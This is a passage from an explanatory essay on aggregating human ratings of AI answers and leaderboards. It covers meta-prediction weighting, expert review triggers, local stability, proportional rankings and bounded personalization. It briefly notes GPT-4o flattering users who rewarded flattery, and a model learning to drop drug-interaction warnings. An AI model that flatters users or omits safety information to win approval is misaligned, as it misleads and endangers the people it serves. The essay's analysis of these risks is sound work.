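Other researchers use the predictions to weight each person's judgment. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask people for the probability that a statement is true and for the average probability they expect others to give. They weight each person by the gap between the two numbers. For example, suppose ordinary raters think Output C is 90 percent likely to be sound and expect an average of 88 percent, while specialists think it is 5 percent likely and expect an average of 85 percent. Each specialist then gets 40 times the weight of an ordinary rater (80 against 2), and the weighted estimate is 21 percent, compared with a plain average of 82 percent.

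An adjusted version of this method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale, across 500 school science statements. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, note that the original surprisingly popular rule doesn't always give better-informed people more weight. Their confidence-based version is designed to, and it outperformed the original on 500 problems. But weights based on the gap would also give great influence to a confident believer in homeopathy who knows that most people disagree.

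### Sending disputed answers to experts

With small panels, the surprisingly popular rule often rejects sound answers. Suppose 20 of the 150 raters judge Output C. About nine panels in ten will include at least one specialist, and one rejection is enough for "reject" to win, because it lowers approval to 95 percent, which is less than the panel predicts. But if 2 percent of raters reject a sound answer by mistake, a third of 20-person panels will include at least one such rejection, and "reject" will win there too.

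That makes the rule better at choosing answers for experts to check than at deciding the outcome. If 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hidden error like C's, the rule would flag about 90 of them, along with 300 sound answers. Experts would then check 390 answers instead of 1,000. If they checked 390 at random, they would find about 39 of the errors.

Specialists and ordinary raters can disagree about AI-generated text, as school teachers and Mechanical Turk workers did in the study mentioned earlier. Disagreement alone doesn't establish which group is right, although OpenAI's uneasy testers were right about GPT-4o.

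#### How a panel should vote

A panel of experts can also share a bias. When Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals about a work that cost $100,000, an average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote was right only 10 percent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so most guessed low when in doubt, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" with about 25 percent of the votes instead of 50.

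Medical reviewers might make the same mistake if they know that dangerous errors are rare and approve whenever they are unsure. A developer could hold back an answer when a quarter of the panel objects, although this would also hold back more answers that are sound.

The developer also has to choose the experts. In the election study by Rutchick and colleagues, self-described experts predicted fewer races correctly than the whole sample did, which suggests choosing experts by testing their relevant knowledge. The panel should answer only the factual question. Ten of the 15 specialists approve of Output A because they belong to the large camp and share its tastes, so a general vote by the panel would repeat the split among the other raters.

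#### Who decides what experts see

The developer can send experts every answer on certain subjects, such as every answer that includes a drug dose. This catches errors that no rater has noticed, but it is expensive, and on political subjects people may disagree about whether a question is factual. If the developer alone decides which subjects go to experts, it can also keep awkward questions away from the panel.

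A developer could use ratings to trigger expert review automatically by combining the surprisingly popular rule with bridging, which shows whether disagreement follows the usual camps. The people who reject Output C come from both camps in proportion to the camps' sizes, while everyone who rejects A comes from the small camp. Sending experts only answers like C would spare them many disputes about taste, but it would miss cases where one camp is better informed, such as the earlier example in which only the small camp recognizes an error.

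Raters could also request a review, as long as they name the suspected error. A camp might request reviews of everything it dislikes, so the developer would probably need to limit requests or allow fewer from raters whose requests seldom uncover an error.

All of these triggers can miss errors, so the experts should also check some approved answers at random. In the Dawid–Skene example, the majority approves 70 answers, 10 of which contain a hidden error. If the experts checked 20 of the 70 at random, they would find about three of the errors, and the developer could estimate how many remain.

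### When one winner is the wrong goal

Experts can't settle a disagreement about taste, and the developer may not need to. People who choose from a list of AI models don't all have to choose the same one, so a leaderboard can serve them better if each sizable group finds a model it likes near the top.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard, like the one Arena uses, ranks the models in the majority's order. If users try only the top three, 40 percent of them will see only the three models they like least.

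In a second population, users are divided into ten groups with different rankings, but everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so a top three of a, b and c includes every user's favorite. For any two models, however, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same leaderboard for both. Arena would need several comparisons from each user to distinguish the two populations.

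#### A guarantee for large groups

Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for each model outside them, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k. With k = 3, the limit is one third. In the first population, 40 percent of users prefer f to a, b and c, so the top three are not locally stable. Replacing c with f fixes this, because every user then has their favorite in the top three.

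A leaderboard should meet the condition at every length. If it does, a favorite shared by 40 percent of users is guaranteed a place in the top three. The small camp in the running example is exactly a third of the raters, so its favorite would be guaranteed a place in the top four.

Haghtalab and colleagues designed a method that chooses which models each user compares. The number of comparisons it needs per user grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of models on the final list. Ideally, no more than 1/k of users would prefer an excluded model, but the method is only proven to keep that share below about 16/k. For lists of 16 or fewer models, this limit is at least 100 percent and so rules out nothing. Turning the selections into a full ranking weakens the guarantee further.

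The method did far better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in a public set of Arena votes and simulated users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users within each cluster had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With somewhat more varied tastes it failed only for the top five, and with very varied tastes it never failed. The new rankings met the condition in every case. An ordinary leaderboard can therefore leave out a large group, but the test doesn't show how many real people are affected, because its groups were based on prompt categories.

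#### A proportional share of the ranking

Local stability guarantees a group one place near the top but doesn't give a larger group more places. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore describe full proportional representation as a stronger goal. Lederer (2025) offers one version in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, requiring that a ranking with a given share of the weight agree with the final result on at least that share of all pairs, rounded down. By contrast, if 51 percent of the weight supports one ranking and 49 percent supports its exact opposite, most classic rules return the first ranking.

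Six models form 15 pairs, so in the first population above, a proportional ranking should agree with the 60 percent on nine pairs and with the 40 percent on six. The order a, f, b, e, c, d does exactly this. Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule finds such rankings by picking the Borda winner, removing it from the list and repeating. After each pick, it reduces the weight of the rankings that supported the winner, so groups that have had less influence so far gain influence over the next place.

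Giving each group a proportional share of the list is fair when raters differ in taste, but not when they disagree about facts. The 15 specialists are a tenth of the raters, so local stability would guarantee only that their favorite answer appears somewhere in the top 11. It would also entitle the other 135 raters to see Output C near the top, even though an answer with a wrong dose shouldn't be on the list at all, however many people like it.

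#### Small portfolios of rankings and models

A website can also publish several rankings. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Opposite votes on the same pair of models canceled out most of them. The single overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70 percent chance of winning in only about 11 percent of votes.

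Language accounted for much of the disagreement. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of the 52 models overall but last in votes cast in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. This may not be a difference in taste, since a model can write worse or make more mistakes in some languages.

Moondra and colleagues fitted 389 rankings, most of them to votes in a particular language, language family or type of task. They counted a ranking as covering a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability. Their simplest method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most remaining votes, and so on. Five rankings covered more than 96 percent of votes, compared with 21 percent for the overall ranking at the same threshold. A set of six models chosen in a similar way covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking.

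The 96 percent figure exaggerates how well five rankings would serve people, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five fits it. Two confident rankings in opposite orders would cover every vote, even if people had voted at random. The data also don't identify the voters, so nobody can check whether one ranking suits the same person over time. The result for six models is closer to a practical choice, but Moondra and colleagues had to estimate each voter's opinion of models they never saw.

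Picking the largest uncovered group each time also leaves the smallest groups until last. A target of 96 percent lets the developer leave out the remaining 4 percent, who may all speak the same few languages.

### Personalized models

A chatbot can go further and learn what each user likes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that a model trained on averaged preferences satisfies everyone only partly. A model that adapts can give short answers to one person and detailed ones to another, which helps people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. The paper cites improvements of 15 to 30 percent over non-personalized models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalized language models.

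Developers can adapt a model to each user without training a complete model for each one. They can put the person's stated preferences and past conversations into the model's context, or train a small set of extra parameters for that person. The paper cites a system that runs thousands of these parameter sets on one graphics processor. New users are harder to serve because the model has little information about them.

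In the running example, personalization solves the problem of Output A by giving A to the large camp and something else to the small camp. It could also help in the Pell Grant example, because a chatbot could mention the grant to students who need it without boring the others.

Training a separate model on each person's approvals makes the problem with Output C worse. The 135 ordinary raters would keep getting fluent answers with wrong doses, and only the 15 specialists would get the correct dose, which they already knew. A specialist's correction can help all users when they share one model, but with fully separate models it would stay in the specialist's own version.

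The same thing could happen with flattery and political beliefs. A personalized model trained on the thumbs-up clicks that GPT-4o received would learn to flatter the people who most enjoy being flattered. Someone who rejects a correct answer about an election result would get fewer correct answers about elections.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that personalized models can create filter bubbles, in which people see only what confirms their views, and value lock-in, in which a model that satisfies people's current preferences too well discourages them from reconsidering. A detailed record of someone's preferences can also reveal private facts, such as health problems, and help a company manipulate that person. But a shared model can narrow opinion too. The paper cites research in which heavy use of language models increased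 the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70 percent.

Its proposed solution is bounded personalization, which sorts behavior into three groups:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

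Under this scheme, a user's approval could change the tone of a medical answer but not the dose. The paper recommends setting the boundaries through a transparent process that people can challenge, and letting users see, correct and delete what a model has learned about them.

To apply the scheme, the developer still has to separate taste from fact, and a single rating is rarely enough to do so. A preference about style can also have factual consequences. Someone who dislikes long answers may consistently reject replies that include warnings about drug interactions. A model trained to treat those rejections purely as a preference for brevity will learn to leave the warnings out.
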